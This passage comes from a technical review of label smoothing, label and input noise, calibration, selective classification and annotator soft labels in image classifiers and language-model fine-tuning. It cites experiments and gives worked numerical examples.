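In another CIFAR-100 run, with 20% of the training labels replaced, smoothing reduced the number of wrong labels the network memorised. Without smoothing, the network predicted the true class for 40% of the mislabelled photos and the wrong label for 18%. At a smoothing rate of 0.2, these figures were 53% and 8%. With smoothing, the network also got slightly more of the correctly labelled training photos right.

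Lukasik and colleagues suggest that smoothing acts as regularisation. In a linear classifier it shrinks the weights, much as weight decay does. They illustrated this with two clusters of points, flipping 5% of the labels in one. The errors shifted the boundary toward that cluster, and smoothing moved it back.

The benefit to calibration depended on the smoothing rate. On CIFAR-100 with noisy labels, a rate of 0.1 lowered the ECE only slightly, from 0.111 to 0.108, and a rate of 0.2 raised it to 0.156. The best accuracy at the higher noise levels came at a rate of 0.6, so a rate chosen for accuracy may well be poor for calibration. Both kinds of loss correction raised the ECE to at least 0.153.

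Distillation from a teacher trained on noisy labels also reversed the earlier finding. For the larger of two networks, smoothing the teacher's training targets raised the student's accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.0% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10. Smoothing may still have erased information about similarities between classes, but the teacher also passed on fewer label errors, which mattered more on these datasets.

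There is a dispute about high noise levels. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argue that noisy labels already act like smoothed ones, so the right response may be a negative smoothing rate. For two classes with flip probability e, if r* is the best smoothing rate for clean labels, they derive the best rate for noisy ones:

r = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

If r* is 0.1, the best rate is about 0.06 when 2% of labels flip and −0.5 when 20% flip. If r* is zero, the formula gives the same targets as backward correction, which are 1.33 and −0.33 in the example above. On several small datasets, Wei and colleagues found that positive rates did best at low noise levels and that negative rates became more competitive as noise increased.

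Their derivation averages over the labels that each input might have received, but a network is usually trained on each photo with one fixed label. If that label is wrong, backward correction raises the target for the wrong class above 1, while smoothing lowers it below 1. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that loss correction has a substantial chance of doing worse than smoothing on inputs that appear only a few times in the training data. This may explain why Lukasik and colleagues found large gains from positive smoothing even at 60% noise.

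With negative rates, the loss also has no minimum, because the target probability is above 1 and no model can output that, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports that training was too unstable to reproduce Wei and colleagues' experiments.

### Confident errors

The main objection to label smoothing is that it makes a model's errors harder to detect. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

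Xia and colleagues plotted these curves for two tasks. On ImageNet, they trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, they trained a network to label every pixel as road, pavement and so on. They varied only the smoothing rate between runs and left out other techniques that alter labels.

At full coverage, the smoothed models made slightly fewer errors than the models trained on ordinary labels. As coverage fell, they soon did worse, and higher smoothing rates widened the gap. With a target of at most 1% risk on ImageNet, every smoothed model had close to zero coverage, because its most confident predictions included so many mistakes that hardly any threshold could meet the target. In one Cityscapes image, both kinds of model mistook part of the pavement for road, but only the smoothed model was highly confident.

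Unfamiliar inputs made the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photos with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and had the convolutional network classify only the 10% of images it was most confident about. It made 168 errors after ordinary training, 470 at a smoothing rate of 0.1, and 905 at 0.3. Most of the additional errors were on sketches. Ordinary labels also worked better in smaller tests on CIFAR-100, tables of customer data and film reviews, though the difference was smaller on the tables.

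These results seem to contradict the rule that symmetric noise preserves the order of a model's confidence. That rule assumes a model that has learned the average label for every input, and real networks fit some inputs better than others. Xia and colleagues explain the damage through the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit. For the class that the model predicts, smoothing changes this derivative by

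α × (1 − probability of error − 1/K)

where α is the smoothing rate and K is the number of classes. A positive value pushes the logit down. Take two photos on which a model is equally confident, although it has a 95% chance of being right on the first and only 40% on the second. With 1,000 classes and a rate of 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push of about 0.095 to the top logit of the first photo and 0.040 to that of the second. The prediction that is more likely to be right loses more confidence.

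The logits of the trained networks are good evidence for this mechanism. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed models had higher top logits when they were wrong than when they were right. The models trained on ordinary labels showed no clear difference. However, the derivation describes single training steps and doesn't prove what a network will do on new data.

It also suggests a repair. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva had proposed earlier, subtracts the mean from the logits v and scores each prediction by

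max v_k / (Σ |v_k|^p)^(1/p)

with the power p chosen on held-out data. Suppose the two largest logits are 12 and 10 for one photo and 16 and 14 for another, and the other 998 are zero. The model's confidence is 0.88 on both. With p = 2, the scores are 0.77 and 0.75, so the photo with the higher top logit now ranks lower. In a smoothed model that photo is more likely to be an error. Normalisation brought the smoothed models close to the ordinary ones at low coverage and kept their lower error rate at full coverage. It did little for models trained on ordinary labels, and it did not fix every image. In one street scene, many wrong pixels kept their high confidence.

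These results are consistent with Müller and colleagues' measurements, because calibration and ranking are different properties. Imagine an ordinary model that is 99% confident on 100 photos and gets 96 right, and 90% confident on another 100 and gets 64 right. Its ECE is 0.145. After smoothing, it is 84% confident on 100 photos and gets 82 right, and 80% confident on the other 100 and gets 78 right. Its ECE falls to 0.02, and it still gets 160 of the 200 photos right. But if each model answers only the half on which it is more confident, accuracy is 96% without smoothing and 82% with it. In this example, smoothing brings average confidence closer to accuracy but makes confidence less useful for telling which answers are right.

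Temperature scaling is therefore the safer way to correct overconfidence in a classifier that may abstain, since it barely changes how the predictions rank by confidence. Xia and colleagues note that published ImageNet models often use label smoothing by default and that their papers sometimes don't mention it, so a developer may download a model with this problem without knowing.

### Smoothing in language-model fine-tuning

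Developers of language models face a similar choice. After pretraining, they usually fine-tune a model on examples of instructions and good responses. At each position in the response, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), a classification problem with tens or hundreds of thousands of classes. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to compare open models before and after such fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models were visibly more overconfident, whichever instruction data their developers had used.

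Their explanation relies on a theorem that sets an upper limit on calibration error when the test data differs from the training data. The limit is higher when the model's internal features largely duplicate one another. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, which makes the explanation plausible. But a higher limit doesn't prove a higher error, and the theorem assumes that pairs of features follow a Gaussian distribution.

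Huang, Lu and Zeng then fine-tuned several models with and without smoothing at a rate of 0.1. These are some of their results on MMLU:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Accuracy, ordinary → smoothed | ECE, ordinary → smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 57.9% → 59.0% | 0.134 → 0.094 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3 | 60.0% → 60.3% | 0.096 → 0.028 |
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 63.8% → 63.6% | 0.113 → 0.073 |
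| Llama3-8B, Tulu3 | 65.1% → 64.6% | 0.050 → 0.012 |
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 65.4% → 64.6% | 0.038 → 0.016 |

Label smoothing improved calibration in every case and changed accuracy by about a percentage point at most. The improvement carried over to exam questions, which differ from the fine-tuning data. The choice of fine-tuning data also affected calibration. Without smoothing, Llama3-8B's calibration error was a third as large after training on OpenHermes as after training on Alpaca. The baseline in these comparisons is ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show whether smoothing beats temperature scaling. They also don't show whether smoothing makes a language model's errors harder to detect, as it does with image classifiers.

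Smoothing helped some small models much less. Among the Llama3 models, the improvement was smaller for those with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to the size of a model's vocabulary relative to its hidden size, which is the number of values it uses to represent its state at each position. They prove that a model with a large vocabulary and a small hidden size cannot concentrate its probability on one token. Such a model cannot become overconfident, so smoothing does little to improve it.

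The reason is that the hidden size limits how far one logit can rise above the rest. If the other logits are all equal, the highest possible probability is

1 / (1 + (V − 1) × exp(−gap))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With a largest possible gap of 12, the limit is 0.84 for a vocabulary of 32,000 but only 0.39 for one of 256,000. The largest gap grows with the square root of the hidden size. Doubling the hidden size raises it from 12 to about 17, and the limit for the larger vocabulary becomes 0.99.

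Gemma2-2B fits this theory badly. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a fairly small hidden size, but after ordinary fine-tuning on Tulu3 its ECE was 0.341, far above that of the larger models. Smoothing cut it to 0.020. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this partly to the model's cap on its logits, but by their own theorem such a cap should make overconfidence harder. Hidden size and vocabulary size are therefore at best a rough guide to where smoothing will help.

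Smoothing also takes up memory, because its loss depends on the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens on Gemma2-2B, a standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes to compute the loss and its gradients, while one written by Huang, Lu and Zeng used 1,164 megabytes.

### Noise on inputs and mixup

The other common approach is to alter the inputs. The simplest version adds random numbers to them, which Bishop showed to be equivalent to penalizing a model whose output changes sharply with small changes in its input. For images, developers more often use random crops and flips, or AugMix, which applies a series of image-processing steps. The label stays correct in all of these methods. Mixup blends both the inputs and the labels of two training examples, so an image that is 70% cat photo and 30% dog photo gets the target 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog".

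Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) compared these methods with smoothing, dropout and several others on images, text and tables of numbers in *Navigating Noise*. They first tuned the learning rate and weight decay of a network without noise, which made the baseline stronger than in many earlier studies. They then kept those settings and gave each method the same budget for tuning its own.

On images, the best methods were AugMix and crops with flips. Each roughly halved the error rate on CIFAR-10 and cut the ECE to between a third and a half of its original value. Mixup and label smoothing also reduced errors on the image datasets but did not improve calibration, and they worsened it on CIFAR-10. These results may differ from Müller and colleagues' because a well-tuned baseline network is probably less overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

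Ferianc and colleagues also tested the image classifiers on photos degraded by 19 kinds of corruption, such as snow, fog and blur. The gains in accuracy mostly remained, but few methods improved the ECE. Mixup gave the best calibration, though it had not helped on clean photos. This is probably because degraded photos lower a model's accuracy, so confidence that was too low on clean photos is about right on degraded ones. The methods that were most accurate on clean photos usually stayed the most accurate on degraded ones, but the calibration ranking changed much more. Good calibration on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration after a shift.

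A test on degraded photos can favour a method trained on similar changes. AugMix had this advantage, but it also ranked well on black-and-white sketches, which look quite different from its training images. The concern is greater for tables of numbers. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs was among the best methods for predicting quantities from tables, including on shifted inputs, but some of those shifts also consisted of added Gaussian noise.

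The ranking also depended on the kind of data. On text, dropout and label smoothing were among the best methods for accuracy, while mixup lowered the ECE particularly well. On tabular data, almost every method improved the calibration of classifiers, but few changed their accuracy much. Combining the two best methods for a task generally worked better than combining three.

Better calibration from mixup may hide a decline in selective classification, as it can with label smoothing. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mixup could cause this decline.

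### Noise on word embeddings

Nobody can add a small random number to a word, but a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added fresh noise to these embeddings during fine-tuning. For a text of L tokens with d numbers each, they drew every noise value evenly between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by

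α / √(L × d)

which keeps the overall size of the noise at about α/√3 however long the text is. They used values of α up to 15. On a sample of the training texts, noise of this size never moved an embedding closer to a different token than to its own, so the method blurs words without replacing them. The target responses stay correct.

Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca data won 29.8% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, and adding noise during fine-tuning raised this to 64.7%. GPT-4 judged the two models' responses to the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval test. Adding noise while fine-tuning on three other datasets raised the win rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so the noise affected the model's way of answering more than its knowledge.

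Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on the training data but a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. It also copied less of the wording of the training responses. But they admit that they don't fully understand why the method works.

Length could also explain the gain, because judges tend to prefer longer answers and the noise increased the average response from 375 characters to 1,062. In a test of this explanation, Llama-1 won 32% of comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning and 62% after fine-tuning with noise. Asking the ordinary model for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate to 48%. Preventing it from stopping early made its answers as long as the noisy model's, but raised its win rate to only 39%. Length therefore explains some of the gain but probably not all of it.

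The size of the gain depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The improvement on Alpaca data was 35 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 14 with ChatGPT. The researchers also trained with three noise levels and reported whichever scored best on AlpacaEval with ChatGPT as the judge, and this selection somewhat favours the noisy models. The gains were smaller with QLoRA, a lower-memory form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and a Llama-1 model with 30 billion parameters improved by at most about two points.

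Jain and colleagues compared 140 pairs of responses themselves, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the model trained with noise in 88 pairs and the ordinary model in 30, with 22 draws, so the model trained with noise won about 75% of the decided pairs. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and gave it a 93% win rate, a larger margin than the human judges found. Win rates don't measure calibration, and the researchers did not rigorously test whether the noise affected the model's toxicity or its refusal of harmful requests.

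## Experiments and audits on wrong labels and annotator disagreement

To measure the effect of fixed wrong labels, researchers corrupt some labels before training and then test the network on labels they trust. Most of these experiments show how much label error a network tolerates, and only a few show a benefit.

### Memorising wrong labels and learning despite them

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on its training photos. It got 9.8% of test photos right, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while the same network trained on the true labels got 86%. On ImageNet, a larger network memorised 95% of about a million random labels. The training settings did not need retuning, and training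 time rose only by a small factor.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. Ordinary regularisation did not reliably prevent networks from fitting wrong labels. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels but did not stop Inception.

A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, reported what looks like the opposite. They kept every correctly labelled example and added many more with random labels. These were the best results at the highest noise levels, on clean test data:

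| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

Both results hold, partly because the two experiments leave different numbers of correct labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced true labels with random ones, so if ten in every eleven of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels are random, only about 4,500 photos are sure to keep their true label. Rolnick and colleagues added random labels to the true ones, so all the true labels remain at the same ratio. They found that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining random ones. More noise also requires more correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

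The noise was also symmetric, meaning the wrong labels were spread evenly across the classes. With ten random labels per correct one and ten classes, cat photos are labeled "cat" 18% of the time and given each other label 9% of the time. Within a batch, the wrong labels' effects on the parameters roughly cancel out, while those of the small surplus of correct labels add up. Rolnick and colleagues checked this by training on the average label instead of random draws, which amounts to very heavy label smoothing. Accuracy then did not fall as the noise level rose.

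The added examples reused the same images with new labels, which might have made the wrong labels easier to tolerate, because no network can fit several contradictory labels for one image. But in a test with 2,500 correct MNIST labels, accuracy was essentially the same when the random labels were attached to images that the network had not seen before.

The length of training matters too. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer network on artificial data much like Huang and colleagues', with a signal patch and a noise patch in each input, but with fixed label flips. It proves that learning has two stages. By the end of the first, the network assigns all training examples, including the mislabelled ones, to their true classes, because it relies mainly on the shared signal. Later it memorises the noise patches of some mislabelled examples to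 fit their wrong labels. If 20% of labels flip in each direction, the error is then at least 10% on a harsh test whose inputs partly reuse noise patches from the training set.

Stopping after the first stage avoids most of the damage, but a developer needs held-out data to know when to stop, and that data may have the same kinds of errors as the training data. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that, for standard image datasets with the usual kinds of artificial noise, accuracy on noisy held-out data still reliably predicts accuracy on clean data.

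Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, some networks reach the best possible accuracy at any symmetric noise rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit is 90%. This tolerance doesn't mean that the errors help, and Rolnick and colleagues note that clean labels always did better than noisy ones for the same amount of data.

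### What wrong labels do inside a network

Umar and colleagues looked for the damage in a network's hidden layers. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and the image's nearest neighbour in that layer is the other image with the closest list. They took the nearest neighbours in one network and measured how close the same pairs were in another. If the first network's neighbours predict the second's better than the reverse, the first holds more information about the images.

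Umar and colleagues found that in very large networks, the last hidden layer held almost the same information whether the training labels were clean or moderately noisy. Information was lost at the final step, where the network computes the logits. In small networks, noisy labels produced slightly more informative hidden layers on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but test error fell only on MNIST. The study used simple networks, and its authors expect that larger datasets and more modern designs need separate tests.

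These measurements suggest that a network can learn useful features from images even when many labels are wrong. In line with this, *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that networks tolerate label noise better if they first train on the same images without labels. On CIFAR-10, longer pre-training raised accuracy at every noise rate.

Training on purely random labels has mixed effects. In Umar and colleagues' tests on MNIST, it made a network's hidden layers less useful for the real task than those of an untrained network. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that on CIFAR-10, pre-training on random labels sometimes helped a network learn new examples and sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

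### Confidence under symmetric and class-dependent noise

*Systematic Evaluation of Label Noise Effects on Accuracy and Calibration* (2025) tested a standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at noise rates from 0% to 60%. Accuracy fell and calibration worsened as noise increased. With 60% class-dependent noise, accuracy was about 38.7%, and the network was so confident in its wrong answers that its expected calibration error (ECE) exceeded 0.35. Symmetric noise at the same rate made the network's predictions less certain and gave an ECE of about 0.09. An AI-written study, reprinted with corrections in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), also found that ECE rose faster under class-dependent noise, reaching 0.35.

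Class-dependent and symmetric noise are not evenly matched at 60%. Researchers usually create class-dependent noise by changing labels to those of similar classes, as Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) do in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*. If 60% of dog photos are labeled "cat", the wrong label is more common than the right one, and a network that learns the labels well will confidently call dogs cats. Under 60% symmetric noise with ten classes, 46% of dog photos are still labeled "dog", and each other label appears on only 6%.

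Rolnick and colleagues' results also point to such a threshold. They skewed the wrong labels on MNIST towards particular classes, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

Below that threshold, class-dependent noise can still cost more accuracy. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a text model that picks among named options, such as which department should handle a message. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. Khan and Misri then replaced some labels either with a random other option or with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confuse with the right one:

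| Noise in training labels | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 0.070 | +6.6 points |
| Symmetric, 10% | 86.7% | 0.064 | −4.6 points |
| Symmetric, 20% | 83.5% | 0.131 | −12.3 points |
| Symmetric, 40% | 78.1% | 0.244 | −24.3 points |
| Confusable option, 20% | 79.4% | 0.089 | −7.2 points |

At a rate of 20%, confusable errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as symmetric ones but produced a lower ECE, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Average confidence was nearly the same in the two runs, at about 71% and 72%. The model trained with confusable errors was better calibrated only because its accuracy had fallen further towards its confidence.

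With 10% noise, the ECE barely moved, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident, so a small change in ECE may mean little. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, and the true drop in accuracy from 10% noise could be as high as 1.7 points. Part of the underconfidence may come from the training software, which adjusted the model's confidence using examples with the same errors.

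Khan and Misri cannot tell whether confusable errors do more harm because they are concentrated on one wrong option or because that option resembles the right one. Rolnick and colleagues' experiment favours the first explanation, since skewing the errors towards randomly chosen classes did slightly more harm than skewing them towards easily confused ones.

Whether noise makes a network underconfident or overconfident depends partly on when training stops. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, found that a CIFAR-100 network trained on clean labels was overconfident, while one trained with a 30% chance of label corruption was underconfident. Validation accuracy peaked after 61 passes through the noisy data and 172 through the clean data, so training on the noisy labels stopped before the network had memorised them. Once a network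 has fitted every label, further training pushes its confidence towards 100%, even on its mistakes.

The two effects can also offset each other. In *ProSelfLC* (2022), networks trained on CIFAR-100 with symmetric label noise were overconfident on mislabelled training photos, underconfident on correctly labelled ones, and only slightly miscalibrated on test photos.

When some classes have noisier labels than others, the network becomes underconfident on the noisier classes and overconfident on the cleaner ones. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every class, so it cannot correct both errors. Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each predicted class, which lowered both the average calibration error and that of the worst class.

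### Whether fixed errors ever help

The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) reports that most studies find label noise harms a model, and that more noise does more harm. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) reports that models trained only on the correctly labelled examples consistently did better on new data than models trained on all the examples, despite having fewer examples to learn from.

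In Khan and Misri's experiments, 2,270 of the 2,818 training examples still had the right label at a noise rate of 20%. A model trained on 2,108 clean examples reached 87.0% accuracy, as good as one trained on the full clean set. Deleting the mislabeled examples would therefore have had almost no effect on accuracy, while keeping them lowered it by 3.4 points if the errors were symmetric and 7.4 if they were confusable. Khan and Misri estimate that training on the full set with confusable errors was only as effective as training on about 455 clean examples.

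There are a few exceptions. The gain that Umar and colleagues found on MNIST was limited to networks too small to memorise the training set. The survey also cites a study in which deliberately adding label noise improved results on CIFAR-10 in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Another study in the survey reports a benefit from noisy communication channels, but this is weaker evidence because the labels themselves may be correct.

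A toy experiment shows a much larger gain. In *Complexity Induction*, Abramov (2026) generated pictures of three shapes in four colours. Each of the 12 combinations was a separate class, so the labels did not indicate that "red circle" and "red triangle" share a colour. Abramov trained a network on ten of the combinations and tested whether it could recognise the other two.

With ordinary labels, the network never predicted the left-out classes, because they never appeared as targets and training only lowered their probability. Abramov then froze the rest of the network and retrained the last layer on soft labels that gave some probability to classes with a word in common. For example, the label for a red triangle gave a little probability to "red circle". Average accuracy on the left-out combinations rose to 77% in one version of the experiment and 41% in another, which left out different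 combinations.

Next, Abramov added mislabeled copies of some pictures to the first stage of training. A red square might appear a second time with the label "red triangle", since the two names share a word. With these consistent errors, accuracy on the missing combinations rose further, to 91% and 61%. The same number of copies with random labels gave only 61% and 43%.

Abramov's networks trained for 200 passes with the mislabelled copies but only 50 without them, so the fairest comparison is between the structured and the random copies. It shows that the gain came from the information in the wrong labels about shared colours and shapes. Accidental errors seldom have this structure, and a developer who knows how the classes are related could give a network that information without mislabelling anything.

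### Audits of natural errors

An auditor looking for real mistakes made by people or software has to decide which labels to check. One well-known method is Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's confident learning. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains that the method trains a network and looks at the probability the network gives to each example's assigned label. A very low probability suggests an error.

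The network should not have trained on the example it checks, because it might have memorised the wrong label. A person still needs to review the examples it flags, since it can also give a low probability to the correct label of an unusual photo. Umar and colleagues cite a 2021 audit by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, which reported that label errors are widespread in the test sets of machine-learning benchmarks and make benchmark results unstable.

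In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to re-annotate parts of MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST, two datasets of digit images. A generative model made the Ambiguous-MNIST images by blending two digits, and a classifier produced their labels. The annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, and each image received about six sets of answers.

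The majority's answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones. Not every difference means the original label was wrong, because MNIST's labels record which digit the writer meant. A sloppy 7 that most people read as a 1 arguably has the right label already. The synthetic images have no intended digit, and the 33% difference shows that the classifier's labels often don't match what people see.

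The choice of test labels changed which model looked best. These are the results for LeNet, a small image network, on the synthetic digits about which annotators disagreed:

| Training labels | Accuracy by the original test labels | Accuracy by the annotators' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from the classifier | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| Annotators' majority | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Annotators' soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% |

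The first model leads by almost 30 points when scored against the original labels but comes last when scored by human judgement. It had learned the classifier's tendencies, and matching them raised its score on the original test labels.

Khan and Misri audited their text dataset by having a model from a different family answer the 1,065 test items independently. It disagreed with 37 of the labels, or 3.5%. The fine-tuned models were wrong on 40% of those items but on only 12% of the others. The disputed items accounted for only about a tenth of the models' mistakes. Accuracy would rise from 86.9% to 88.0% if either the original label or the auditing model's answer counted as correct.

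### Why natural errors are seldom symmetric

A person who mislabels a cat is more likely to write "dog" than "truck". Khan and Misri saw signs of the same tendency in their text data. On questions with named options, the second model chose the most confusable option in 16 of 33 disagreements (48%), compared with the 27% expected if it had picked evenly among the wrong options. With so few cases, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The disagreements are also between two language models, so they don't show how human annotators err.

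Cleaning a dataset can make the remaining errors less random. When Khan and Misri used a language model to write examples, they had the same model answer each one in a second pass, without seeing the intended label, and kept only the examples where the answer matched that label. This check removes most accidental errors, because a model is unlikely to make the same slip twice, but it cannot remove a misconception that both passes share. Comparing two human annotators' labels would likewise miss errors that came from both misreading the same instruction.

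Experiments with symmetric noise are a poor guide to the mistakes left in a carefully checked dataset, which are fewer but more likely to follow a pattern that a model can learn.

### Errors in test data

A wrong label in a test set cannot act as regularisation, because it never affects the model's parameters. It affects only the score.

Symmetric errors in test labels mostly compress the differences between models. Let a be a model's true accuracy, e the share of test labels that are wrong, and K the number of classes. If the errors fall at random and go evenly to the other classes, the measured accuracy is on average

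a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e/(K − 1)

With ten classes and 5% wrong labels, a model that is truly 92% accurate scores 87.4%, and one that is 90% accurate scores 85.6%. The better model still scores higher, though by a slightly smaller margin. This helps explain why developers can still use noisy held-out data to decide when to stop training.

Systematic label errors in a test set can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 5% of the test photos show small dogs but are labeled "cat". One model classifies 92% of all photos correctly, including every small dog. Another classifies 90% correctly but calls every small dog a cat. Scored against the given labels, the first model gets 87% and the second gets 95%. This kind of reversal occurred with Pavlovic and colleagues' synthetic digits. Despite their results on training noise, Rolnick and colleagues stress that experts need to check test sets. Errors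 in an answer key for reinforcement learning differ from test-set errors because the key supplies the training signal.

### Disagreement as information

Some images have no obvious correct label, though audits usually look for one. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues published CIFAR-10H, which gives CIFAR-10 photos soft labels based on about 50 people's answers per photo. Networks trained on these labels did better on unfamiliar kinds of images, as *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) recounts.

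One explanation is that annotators' labels together contain information that a single label discards. In CIFAR-10H, annotators nearly agree on some photos and split substantially on others. *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) takes this as evidence that the disagreement reflects how ambiguous each photo is, rather than uniform noise. Label smoothing, by contrast, softens the labels of sharp and blurred photos equally.

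Pavlovic and colleagues offer another explanation, that human soft labels act mainly as a regulariser. They also point out a flaw in the earlier evidence. Collecting many labels per photo can change the majority label, so a gain in accuracy may come from fixing wrong labels and have nothing to do with softness. To separate the two effects, they trained networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels, and on the full soft labels. These are the changes in LeNet's accuracy, in percentage points, judged by the new majority labels:

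| Test images | From original to majority labels | From majority to soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| MNIST, annotators divided | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic, annotators divided | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Relabelling made little difference on MNIST, where few labels had changed, but a large difference on the synthetic digits. Soft labels brought further gains in every group, although on MNIST these were often small compared with the variation between training runs.

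The effect on calibration was larger. Pavlovic and colleagues did not rely on the ECE here, because it considers only the top class and ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distribution:

Σ q_c log(q_c / p_c)

where q_c is the share of human judgement for class c and p_c is the model's probability. It is zero when the two match. If people split 0.7 to 0.3 between "cat" and "dog", a model that says 0.99 and 0.01 has a divergence of about 0.78.

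On the MNIST images that divided annotators, LeNet's average divergence was 1.66 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on soft labels. On images that annotators labeled unanimously, it was about 0.18 with either kind of label. Some of the improvement with soft labels is to be expected, since those networks trained on the same kind of target that divergence is measured against.

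Several findings fit the regularisation account. Soft labels lowered the networks' confidence and made separate training runs agree more closely. They also improved accuracy on test images that nobody found ambiguous, where information about ambiguity could not help.

The labels had to be soft on the images that annotators found ambiguous. LeNet's confidence on MNIST images correlated more strongly with the share of unsure annotators after training on human soft labels (−0.70) than after training on majority labels (−0.47). Networks trained on the synthetic dataset's original labels, which were also soft, showed almost no such correlation and diverged most from human judgement. Many of those labels also favoured the wrong digit, so this is not a clean test of softness alone. A better test would shuffle the human soft labels among images with the same majority label, which would keep the average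 softness but remove the information about individual images.

The two accounts are therefore compatible. Human soft labels regularise a network, but they probably improve calibration because they carry information about which images are ambiguous. They may also avoid the damage that label smoothing does to selective classification. Pavlovic and colleagues saw lower confidence on some highly ambiguous images, but they call this preliminary. Their experiments used only digits and small networks. About six annotations per image were enough for the gains in calibration, which makes the method much cheaper than collecting 50, as CIFAR-10H did.

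Disagreement is most clearly informative when the question is a matter of opinion. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (2026) examines tasks in which people rate items on a scale. Reducing the ratings to a single label, for example by averaging them, made models systematically miscalibrated. Training on the full distribution of ratings improved calibration, kept accuracy competitive, and left less miscalibration to correct afterwards.

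For such tasks, the goal is to match the spread of human opinion, but for a photo of a real animal, matching it is only a substitute for identifying the animal correctly. If seven people in ten mistake a blurred dog for a cat, a model that reports 70% confidence in "cat" matches the annotators perfectly but still misidentifies the dog.

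## Pretraining experiments with corrupted, random and toxic data

Language models first learn from huge amounts of unlabelled web text, some of it abusive and some of it gibberish from broken web pages. Picture generators learn from web images whose captions often don't match. Developers usually filter out some of this material. Beam's developers, for example, removed content that was not safe for work and scrubbed sensitive personal information, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Several research teams have pretrained models with and without such flawed data to test whether it always does harm.

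### Toxic text and entangled features

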